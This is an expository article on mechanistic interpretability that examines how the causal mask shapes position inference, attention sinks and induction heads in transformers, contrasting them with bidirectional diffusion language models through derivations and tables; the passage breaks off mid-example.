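# Effects of the Causal Mask in Transformer Interpretability: Position, Attention Sinks and Induction

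## The causal mask, diffusion language models and the three findings

A causal mask is a rule inside a language model that lets each token (a word or a piece of a word) draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Most language models built on the transformer, the neural network architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this mask because they are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. They developed and tested their methods mostly on autoregressive transformers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Which results carry over to other kinds of model is still an open question.

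Diffusion language models generate text by filling in blanks over several passes, and most of them use bidirectional attention, in which every token may attend to every other token. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. At that scale, it makes practical sense to ask whether findings from causal models would hold without the mask. Three findings are good test cases because a plausible argument ties each of them to the mask: causal models infer token positions even when nothing in the input encodes them, they attend heavily to the first token, and they continue repeated patterns by copying from earlier text.

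### Attention with and without the mask

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates all the vectors layer by layer. Attention heads do the part of the work that moves information between tokens. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, with weight matrices that come from training. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$, and $v_j$ is the information that travels if the score is high. Write $d$ for the length of the key vectors and $S_i$ for the set of positions that token $i$ may attend to. Then

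$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \in S_i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which makes every weight $A_{ij}$ positive and makes each attending token's weights sum to 1. Another matrix maps $r_i$ back to the size of $x_i$, and the head adds the result to the token's vector.

The mask affects attention only through $S_i$, which contains positions 1 to $i$ under a causal mask and the whole sequence under bidirectional attention. For example, if all the dot products are equal for the four tokens *the cat sat down*, the weights depend only on the mask.

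| Attending token | Causal mask: weights on *the*, *cat*, *sat*, *down* | Bidirectional: weights on the same four |
|---|---|---|
| *the* | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| *cat* | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| *sat* | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| *down* | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Averaged over the four rows, *the* receives 52% of the attention under the causal mask and *down* receives 6%. Under bidirectional attention, each receives 25%. This imbalance exists before any training. It is milder than the attention sinks described below, since each token spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens it can attend to.

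Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head and layer, whatever its query and key are. Its vector therefore never depends on the rest of the text. Many models start every input with a special BOS ("beginning of sequence") token. In those models, the first position holds the same vectors for every input, and every later token can attend to it.

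The other, more general consequence is that a token's representation depends only on its prefix, because token $i$ collects information only from positions up to $i$, and those positions did the same in every layer below. Adding *quickly* after *down* leaves the representations of *down* and every token before it unchanged. Engineers can therefore store the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them, which is called KV caching. Bidirectional attention breaks KV caching because each new token can change the representations of all the old ones. *WeDLM* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a key reason why diffusion language models often run no faster in practice than well-optimised autoregressive ones.

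### The residual stream and position

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gave interpretability much of its vocabulary. It calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output back, so after layer $\ell$ the stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers so far. Heads can combine into circuits because a head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote, unless something in between has erased it.

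Position can enter the attention formula only through $S_i$. Under bidirectional attention, $S_i$ is the same for all tokens, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. Without another source of position information, a bidirectional transformer cannot distinguish *dog bites man* from *man bites dog*. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) contrasts this with the causal case, where the symmetry fails because $S_i$ grows from left to right.

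The usual remedy is a positional encoding, an explicit signal of each token's position. Older designs add a position vector to the token's embedding, which puts position directly into the residual stream. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. RoPE adds no position vector to the residual stream. A transformer or layer with no positional encoding is called NoPE.

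### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text into a product of next-token predictions, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, and trains on all positions of a text at once. This training requires the causal mask, because without it position $i$ could attend to position $i+1$ and read off the token it has to predict.

Masked diffusion hides the answers by other means. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text they draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and replace each token, with probability $t$, by a placeholder, the mask token [MASK]. (The mask token and the causal mask share a word and nothing else.) The model receives the damaged text $x_t$ and predicts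 the original tokens $x_0$ at the hidden places. The loss counts only those places:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{MASK}]\, \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

The factor $1/t$ compensates for the small number of tokens hidden when $t$ is small. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share of the text, while LLaDA varies the share from 0 to 1. This makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so LLaDA is a proper generative model. It doesn't need a causal mask and doesn't use one.

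To generate, LLaDA starts from the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. In each denoising step it predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. A step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ re-masks a share $s/t$ of the predicted tokens. In theory the choice should be random, but Nie and colleagues also tried keeping the predictions in which the model had most confidence. With six blanks and three equal steps, the shares are 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so two tokens survive each time. An invented example, after the prompt *Last night the cat*:

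| Stage | Text after the prompt |
|---|---|
| Start | [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] |
| After step 1 | [MASK] on the [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] |
| After step 2 | slept on the [MASK] [MASK] sofa |
| After step 3 | slept on the old green sofa |

When the model fills in *slept*, it can already attend to *on the* to the right. The last step also shows a weakness described in *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025). The model outputs a separate distribution for each blank and no joint distribution over them, so nothing in that step ensures that *old* and *green* go together. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes the same basic scheme, with a fixed prompt, a row of mask tokens and several positions filled per step.

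### Three findings from causal models

**Position without positional encodings.** A causal transformer trained without positional encodings (NoPE) still learns where tokens are in the sequence. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that such models, with 1.3 billion parameters, perform nearly as well as models with explicit encodings, and attributes this to the causal mask. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causal NoPE model can represent both a token's absolute position and the distance between two tokens.

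**Attention sinks on the first token.** An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content explains. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the phenomenon while trying to save memory. They let a model keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, and its predictions became far worse as soon as the opening tokens dropped out. For Llama-2-13B, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the original tokens' meaning is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

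Losing the opening tokens hurt some models much more than others. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90, while MPT-7B's rose from about 15 to 460. Keeping one initial token was enough to prevent the rise in both models, but Llama-2-7B needed about four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a model needs several initial tokens when its training texts did not all start with the same token.

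Their explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. Nearly all later tokens can attend to the opening tokens, which makes those the easiest to train as sinks. Softmax would then explain why a sink forms, and the causal mask would explain why it forms at position zero. The experiments support the claim that position matters more than content, but they do not test the mask's role, since every model had a causal mask.

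**Induction from the prefix.** Given a text of the form A B … A, language models tend to predict B. Elhage and colleagues traced this to a circuit of two attention heads in a small transformer with two layers and no feed-forward parts:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends one place to the left and writes a record of A into B's residual stream.
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the later A forms a query from A. The key at B now carries the record of A, so the two match and the head attends to B.
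3. The head copies B's identity to the later A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

A single layer cannot do this, because the key at B would contain no information about the token before it. To rule out ordinary word statistics as the explanation, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still found their matches. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines the link between these heads and in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models but keeps the same core.

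Induction heads can also show attention sinks. When the current token has no earlier match, an induction head attends to the first token. Elhage and colleagues note that the value vectors at such default positions are small, so this attention carries almost no information.

### Four differences that tend to travel together

Model families can differ in at least four ways that bear on these findings: the attention mask, the softmax normalization, the training objective and the order in which they generate text. Each can vary separately, so a difference between an ordinary autoregressive model and LLaDA is not necessarily due to the mask.

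The order of generation is the easiest to confuse with the mask. LLaDA can divide its answer into blocks and write them from left to right, with bidirectional attention throughout. *Why mask diffusion does not work* argues that left-to-right generation is probably still the most reliable order for such models. WeDLM does the reverse, filling in several blanks at a time under a strict causal mask. It moves the known tokens to the front of the processing order but keeps their logical positions in the text, so a blank can use a known word to its right in the sentence. Masks can also be partial. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), attention is bidirectional within a block and causal between blocks.

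Training objectives can also fall between autoregressive and diffusion. Dream-7B is a diffusion model that began as an autoregressive one. Its attention is bidirectional, but it still uses each position to predict the next token (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*).

Diffusion language models don't have to be transformers. *DiffuMamba* (2025) trains on the standard masked diffusion objective but replaces attention with bidirectional Mamba layers, which pass a running state along the sequence.

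| Model | Mask | Softmax attention | Predicts | Order of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical autoregressive model | causal | yes | next token | left to right |
| LLaDA | bidirectional | yes | hidden tokens | any order, or left to right by blocks |
| Dream-7B | bidirectional | yes | hidden tokens, each from the position before | any order |
| WeDLM | causal, after reordering | yes | hidden tokens | several at once, extending a left-to-right prefix |
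| DiffuMamba | none (bidirectional Mamba layers) | no | hidden tokens | over denoising steps |

Softmax can be changed without changing the mask. One variant, SoftMax-off-by-One, adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's weights may sum to less than 1 and it can attend to almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter causal model this way. Its perplexity was 19.90 with one opening token kept in memory and 18.01 with four. A matching model trained with a learnable dummy token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with only that opening token kept in memory. At this small scale, relaxing the normalization did not end the reliance on the start of the text. *Retrofitting Linear Attention into Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits a softmax-free form of attention into existing diffusion models.

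A comparison between LLaDA and a Llama model changes the mask, the objective and the order of generation at once. Careful experiments remove some of these differences but don't always isolate the mask. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained autoregressive and diffusion models with the same architecture and data, but the two groups still differ in both mask and objective. The difference in objective matters because it changes how the induction head builds its query. In the textbook circuit, the head builds it from the visible token A. In a diffusion model, the position to be filled holds a mask token, whose embedding is the same at every blank, so the head has to build its query from the neighbouring tokens. This change results from hiding tokens, so it would also occur under a causal mask.

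### What can happen to a finding, and how to tell

Without the mask, a finding can vanish, move or change form. It vanishes if the model no longer has the ability or pattern. This would be expected of position in a bidirectional NoPE model, which by the symmetry argument has no positional information to learn from. A finding moves if the same pattern appears elsewhere in the sequence, such as a sink in the middle of the text. It changes form if the model still does the job but with a different circuit, such as induction that copies from later text as well as earlier text.

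"Without the mask" can mean training a new model with bidirectional attention or removing the mask from a model that was trained with one. Only retraining shows whether a model would learn the same solution without the mask. A causal model that breaks when the mask is removed may just be receiving inputs that its weights weren't trained to handle.

A proof that an architecture cannot compute something with any choice of weights is the strongest available evidence that a finding must disappear in that architecture. A proof that suitable weights exist is much weaker evidence that the finding will occur, because training may never reach those weights. Training experiments show what models learn, and they can identify the mask as the cause if nothing else varies, but most use small models.

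Interventions on trained models test what a given network relies on. The standard method is ablation, which removes or replaces part of the network and measures the loss. Ablation gives better evidence of use than a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from the network's activations, because information can be present without having any effect. But according to Barez and colleagues, an identified circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour, and other parts can often take over when one is removed. The collapse of Llama-2 without its opening tokens proves that it depends on them, but not that a bidirectional model would need a sink anywhere.

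Large diffusion models give more direct evidence on that question, and at realistic scale. Rulli and colleagues found sinks in them, some of which shift from one denoising step to the next. But these models also have a different training objective and generation order, and Dream was initialized with weights from a causal model, so the missing mask is only one of several possible causes of the sinks' behavior.

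## Mathematical results on position without positional encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that bidirectional models such as BERT become bag-of-words models without positional encodings. They can use which words occur and how often, but not their order. This holds for any weights, and the proof is only a few lines long.

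### The symmetry of bidirectional attention

Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ has the same rows in a different order. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d}$, the scores of an attention head form the matrix $XMX^\top$. Reordering the tokens gives

$$(PX)\,M\,(PX)^\top = P\,(XMX^\top)\,P^\top ,$$

which is the old score matrix with its rows and columns reordered. Softmax normalizes each row separately, so the attention weights reorder in the same way: $A(PX) = P\,A(X)\,P^\top$. The head's output is then

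$$A(PX)\,PX\,W_V^\top = P\,A(X)\,P^\top P\,X\,W_V^\top = P\,A(X)\,X\,W_V^\top ,$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity. Feed-forward layers, normalization and the addition to the residual stream all work on one row at a time, so reordering passes through them too. A whole stack of layers $F$ therefore satisfies $F(PX) = P\,F(X)$, which is permutation equivariance.

A bidirectional NoPE masked diffusion model cannot predict different distributions over words at different masked positions. All mask tokens share one embedding, so if $P$ swaps two of them, the input is unchanged and $PX = X$. Permutation equivariance, $F(PX) = P\,F(X)$, then gives $F(X) = P\,F(X)$, so the outputs at the two positions are equal.

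In the earlier example, *Last night the cat* is followed by six blanks. If the model puts its most likely word in each blank, it writes the same word six times. If it samples, it may get different words, but *slept on the old green sofa* is exactly as likely as *sofa the green on slept old*. Filling in a few blanks first doesn't help, because a visible word changes the prediction at all the remaining blanks equally, wherever that word is. Shuffling the prompt doesn't change the predictions either. Such a model could learn at most which words tend to occur together.

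The causal mask breaks the symmetry because each position can attend to a different number of tokens, so moving a token to another position changes how many tokens it can attend to.

A single causal layer can count the tokens in the prefix, but distinguishing their order takes a second layer. In the first layer, the full stop in *dog bites man .* attends to the same four tokens as the full stop in *man bites dog .*, so its output is the same in both sentences. The output at *bites* differs, because it summarizes *dog bites* in one sentence and *man bites* in the other. In the second layer, the full stop can attend to *bites* and pick up this difference.

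### Counting with a marked first token

The counting is easiest to follow when the sequence starts with a BOS token at position 0. If a head attends equally to every token the causal mask allows, and the BOS token has value 1 while every other token has value 0, then at position $i$ the head averages $i+1$ values, one of which is 1, so its output is $1/(i+1)$.

| Position $i$ | Output with causal mask | Output with bidirectional attention over ten tokens |
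|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under bidirectional attention, every token averages the same ten values, so the result encodes the length of the text but not the token's position.

This head is the core of a theorem by Kazemnejad and colleagues, which the previous section mentioned without its proof. They show that weights exist with which the first layer of a causal NoPE transformer writes each token's absolute position into the residual stream. The construction reserves three coordinates of the token vectors:

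1. The first coordinate is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for the BOS token only, and the third is 0, an empty slot.
2. The keys read the first coordinate, so all keys are equal and every visible token gets the same weight, whatever the query.
3. The values read the second coordinate. With $t = i+1$ for the number of visible tokens, the head writes $1/t$ into the third.
4. The feed-forward layer turns $1/t$ into $t$.

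A second theorem shows how to derive relative position from absolute position. Once the residual stream contains $t$, a later layer can build a query whose first two entries are $(1, -t)$ and, for the token at position $m$ (counted the same way), a key whose first two entries are $(m, 1)$. Their dot product adds $m - t$ to the score, which is minus the distance between the two tokens. This biases the head toward nearby tokens, much as an explicit relative encoding would. The remaining entries of the query and key can still compare content.

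It is unclear how far this result applies to trained models. Step 4 relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a wide enough feed-forward layer can compute the function but puts no limit on how wide the layer must be. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) calls this a practical limitation. The concern is plausible because the gap between $1/t$ and $1/(t+1)$ shrinks from about 0.009 at $t = 10$ to about 0.000001 at $t = 1000$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, $1/1000$ and $1/1001$ round to the same number. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also treats the $1/t$ signal as weaker than learned absolute encodings.

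The theorem also does not establish whether training would produce these weights. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models, their NoPE model most resembled one with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned bias for each range of distances. It least resembled models with absolute encodings or RoPE. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the mask works as a general-purpose encoding. In its experiments, the training data favoured particular positions. Models with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE learned these position biases at both ends of the sequence, with or without the mask, but a causal model without encodings learned one only at the beginning. If the mask let the model simulate a positional encoding, the model should have been able to learn a bias towards any position.

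### Position when no token is marked

Kazemnejad and colleagues' head tracks position through one special token's share of an average, which shrinks as the average covers more tokens. Without a special token, the averages still change along the sequence because later positions average over more tokens. Two accounts describe how a model could use this change, and a toy calculation shows how they are related.

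Suppose a head attends uniformly and the value vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. (Random vectors in many dimensions come close to this.) A token that can attend to $m$ tokens gets the average $o_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \le m} v_k$. For $m < n$,

$$\lVert o_m \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m}, \qquad o_m \cdot o_n = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \cos(o_m, o_n) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} .$$

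The first account is about the lengths of the averages, which shrink along the sequence. The second is about the angles between them. Neighbouring averages point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine is 0.95 between the ninth and tenth averages but 0.32 between the first and tenth.

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) derived how the variance of the attention output depends on position in a causal transformer with random weights. If the weights and the coordinates of the $d$-dimensional input vectors have standard deviation $\sigma$, each coordinate of the attention output at the $m$-th token has variance $d^2\sigma^4/m$. With their settings, $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the variance falls from 0.094 at the first token to 0.0002 at the 512th. The derivation requires almost uniform attention,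 which weights this small produce.

This signal survives layer normalization, even though normalization rescales every vector to the same size, because the attention output is first added to the token's own vector in the residual stream. Rescaling the sum preserves the proportions of its two parts. By Chi and colleagues' formulas, the token's own vector supplies 0.4% of the variance at the first position and 68% at the 512th. A later layer could read position from that ratio.

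Chi and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each token's position from the output of a frozen, randomly initialized network. They fed the network fresh random vectors in place of word embeddings so that the classifier could not memorize word order. The classifier recovered position, and did better as they added layers. For comparison, always guessing the middle of a 512-token sequence would miss by 128 positions on average. Because the network was untrained, the position information had to come from its architecture.

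Because $1/m$ flattens out, the theory also predicts that late positions are harder to tell apart than early ones, which matches earlier probes of trained NoPE models. Under bidirectional attention over $L$ tokens, the variance is $d^2\sigma^4/L$ at every position, which Chi and colleagues offer as the reason BERT fails to converge without positional encodings. When they checked a trained 162-million-parameter NoPE model, the lowest layer showed the predicted decline, but higher layers departed from it. The theory assumes that all input tokens differ and that the weights are random, and neither is true of a trained language model.

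Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy propose the second account in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. Attention at two neighbouring tokens averages almost the same set of earlier vectors, so the tokens' own vectors should be similar, and a model could in principle work out positions from the pairwise similarities. For each token, they measure how often the nearer of two earlier tokens is also the more similar one, which would happen about half the time by chance. They trained small six-layer models on tasks that depend on position, such as reversing a string of digits, and then applied the same kind of score to the variances to measure how well they were ordered.

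| Task (trained model) | Signal | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | similarity | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Reversal | variance | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Ordering | similarity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Ordering | variance | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Indexing | similarity | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
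| Indexing | variance | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The similarity signal persists better than the variance signal in the upper layers for reversal and ordering. For indexing, where the model has to find the first occurrence of a digit, the variance score is higher in five of the six layers. In untrained models, both signals are strong after the first layer, with scores of at least 0.90. The similarity pattern depends on the usual small initial weights and mostly disappears if they are ten times larger. This fits the toy calculation, because large weights make attention far from uniform.

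Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict position from one signal at a time. Similarity to the last token gave the best predictions in almost every layer, in both trained and untrained models. In untrained models, the probe that read the full vectors did worst, and they conclude that such networks hold no fixed code for absolute position. Chi and colleagues' classifier, however, did predict position from the vectors of an untrained network. The tests may explain why the results differ. Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on strings of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4, so the probes could not rely on anything tied to particular tokens. Chi and colleagues trained and tested on vectors from the same random distribution.

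Zuo and colleagues found no similarity pattern in a bidirectional model, but they had to give that model learned positional encodings to make it converge, so the two models differ in more than the mask. The equivariance proof is much better evidence of the mask's role. Zuo and colleagues also acknowledge that neither signal is fully informative, although the trained models reach nearly perfect accuracy on some position-dependent tasks.

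The two accounts are closer than this contest suggests. In the toy calculation, the dot product $o_m \cdot o_n = 1/n$ doesn't depend on the earlier token at all. The cosine rises towards nearby tokens only because their vectors are shorter, and shrinking length is what the variance account describes. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, proved essentially this for a stripped-down causal transformer with no learned weights and no feed-forward layers, but with a residual stream and softmax attention. After one layer and normalization, the expected score between the token at position $i$ and an earlier one at $j$ (counting from 1) has the form

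$$\frac{g(i)}{h(i)\,h(j)} ,$$

where $h(j)$ is the length of the vector at $j$ before normalization. Since $h$ falls along the sequence, a token in the second layer scores nearer tokens higher. With orthogonal inputs, the fifth token scores the first four at 0.10, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. That is a faint preference, but in simulations it grew stronger in the third and fourth layers.

So the same averaging produces both signals, and they diverge only when learned weights start to change the vectors. Kim and colleagues trained a NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters and found the predicted preference for nearby tokens in its second layer, where the learned query and key matrices make it much stronger than in the version without weights. They could not explain why the first feed-forward layer appears to flip the pattern and the next normalization flips it back.

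### Identical tokens

All of this depends on the tokens being different. Suppose that every token in the sequence is the same, the first one included. Then all the value vectors equal some $v$, and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \in S_i} A_{ij}\, v = v \sum_{j \in S_i} A_{ij} = v ,$$

because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. It makes no difference how many tokens are in $S_i$ or how the head spreads its attention over them. Every position gets the same output, so every position enters the next layer with the same vector, and the argument repeats to the top of the network. The causal mask then provides no position information whatsoever.

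Relative encodings don't solve this problem, because they change only the weights $A_{ij}$. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to prove that transformers with relative encodings inside the softmax cannot approximate every continuous function on sequences, however deep or wide they are. The counterexample is a function that outputs a large number at the first position and zero at all the others. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point for causal models and names RoPE among the encodings that fail. Models with only relative encodings did poorly on synthetic tasks that have uniform inputs and require absolute position.

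*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves a more general result. A model can't recover position if position enters only through normalized attention weights, even if those weights depend in any way on the two positions, the length of the text and the preceding vectors. The theorem doesn't cover models with a distinguished start token, where the counting head can recover position because one token has a different value from the rest.

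A diffusion model that starts without a prompt or a BOS token begins with a row of identical mask tokens. In the first denoising step, it must therefore predict the same distribution at every position, even with both RoPE and a causal mask. A prompt solves this problem for RoPE, because each mask token is then at a different distance from the prompt tokens. A bidirectional NoPE model would still predict the same distribution at every masked position.

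A long stretch of repetition in ordinary text comes close to the case of a single repeated token. If a token attends uniformly to $n$ tokens with average value $\bar v$, adding one more token with value $b$ moves the average by $(b - \bar v)/(n+1)$, which is tiny for large $n$. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a version of this for causal attention whose positional encodings fade with distance. It shows that repeating the last token changes the final representation by an amount that tends to zero as the sequence grows, so such a model will struggle to count the repeats.

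The identical-token result also depends on the softmax normalization, which makes the weights on visible tokens sum to 1. Yin and colleagues' StableMask adds dummy scores at the positions of future tokens, includes them in the softmax and then discards their weights. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall shrinks along the sequence, so even identical tokens get output vectors of different lengths. The SoftMax-off-by-one variant from the previous section has a similar effect. With all scores at zero, $m$ visible tokens receive a total weight of $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.5 at the first position, 0.67 at the second and 0.75 at the third. Under bidirectional attention, the total would be the same at every position.

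### Absolute position in models with RoPE

RoPE makes each score depend on the distance between two tokens, so one might expect a RoPE model to have no notion of absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show that the causal mask lets it back in through the denominator of the softmax. Suppose that a head's scores depend on distance alone, so that the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $f(i-j)$. With positions numbered from 0, write

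$$Z_i = e^{f(0)} + e^{f(1)} + \dots + e^{f(i)}$$

for the denominator at position $i$. Under a causal mask, token $i$ then gives token $j$ the weight $e^{f(i-j)}/Z_i$. Distance alone fixes the numerator. The denominator $Z_i$ gains a term with every new position, so a token's weight on, say, its left neighbour depends on where in the text the pair stands.

The function $f$ determines how long this effect lasts. If $f = 0$, the head weights all distances equally and $Z_i = i + 1$, as in the counting example. If $f(d) = -d \ln 2$, each further step back halves a token's contribution, and $Z_i = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + 2^{-i} = 2 - 2^{-i}$.

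| Position $i$ | $Z_i$ for $f = 0$ | Weight on itself | $Z_i$ for $f(d) = -d \ln 2$ | Weight on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 0.533 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.998 | 0.500 |

In the second case, the weights have nearly stopped changing by position 9, so a token there is hard to distinguish from one at position 900. Ruscio and colleagues state the general rule that if the sum of $\exp f(d)$ converges, the dependence on position fades at a rate determined by the tail of $f$.

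RoPE on its own never meets that condition. For a fixed query and key, its score is a sum of cosines of the distance, which can't fall below some fixed value. Every new token therefore adds at least a fixed positive amount to $Z_i$, which grows without limit. The halving example is closer to ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. Still, a RoPE head that strongly prefers recent tokens can behave like the halving case over a long stretch of text. In both cases, the proportional change in $Z_i$ is largest over the first few tokens, where Ruscio and colleagues also measured most of the position leakage in trained RoPE models.

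Without the mask, the denominator still varies with position. Ruscio and colleagues treat it as the same for every query, because a bidirectional head always sums over all $T$ tokens. The number of terms is fixed, but their distances depend on the query's position, because the first token has all its neighbours on one side and a token in the middle has them on both. With ten tokens and the halving rule applied in both directions, the denominator is 1.998 for the first token, 2.906 for the fifth and 1.998 again for the last. Bidirectional attention with a relative encoding therefore has its own position signal, the distance to the nearest edge. If $f$ differs between left and right, as RoPE allows, the denominators at the two edges can differ too.

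Position can also enter through the attention scores, not only through the denominator. The derivation assumes that scores depend on distance alone, but in a causal model this can stop being true after the first layer. The residual stream then carries traces of position, for the reasons Chi, Zuo and Kim and their colleagues describe, and these traces enter the queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. Kim and colleagues simulated a weightless causal transformer with RoPE and found that, from the second layer on, scores at the same distance varied with the pair's position in the sequence, with the earliest keys standing out. The pattern did not appear when they removed the mask.

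## Mathematical results on why attention sinks form

A causal mask can make the first position distinguishable even without a positional encoding, but that alone doesn't make it an attention sink. A full explanation has to cover why heads concentrate attention on a single token and why that token is usually the first. Xiao and colleagues attributed the concentration to softmax and the token's position to the causal mask, and the mathematical results mostly support this.

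### A harmless place for attention

When no token in the text is relevant to a softmax head, the head still adds a weighted average of value vectors to the residual stream. That average is small only if the value vectors happen to cancel or most of the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose one token in a 20-token text has a value vector of length 0.02, the other 19 have value vectors of length 1, and all 20 vectors are at right angles to each other. If the head attends evenly, its output has length 0.22. If it puts 0.95 on the small-valued token and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the rest, the output has length 0.022, a tenth as much. To get that weight, the small-valued token's score must exceed the others by $\ln(19 \times 19) \approx 5.9$. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the same weight requires a margin of 10.5, because the softmax sums over more tokens.

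Nothing here uses the causal mask. The argument works for any set of visible tokens that contains a harmless one, wherever it stands.

Trained models fit the account well. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token, whose value vector is small. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They trained small language models in which every head had an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. They counted a head as having a sink at a position if that position received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In the ordinary model, 18.18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, and 73.34% had a sink on the extra key. When the extra key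 had a large fixed value vector instead, only 1.51% of heads had a sink on it and 25.88% had one on the first token. So a sink doesn't have to be a token, but its value has to contribute little to the head's output. Sinks also failed to form with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1.

### A task that requires a sink

These experiments leave open whether a softmax model could manage without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one kind of task it cannot. The model has to output zero at every position except one. At a marked trigger token, it has to output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. With a single number as each token's content, an input might look like this:

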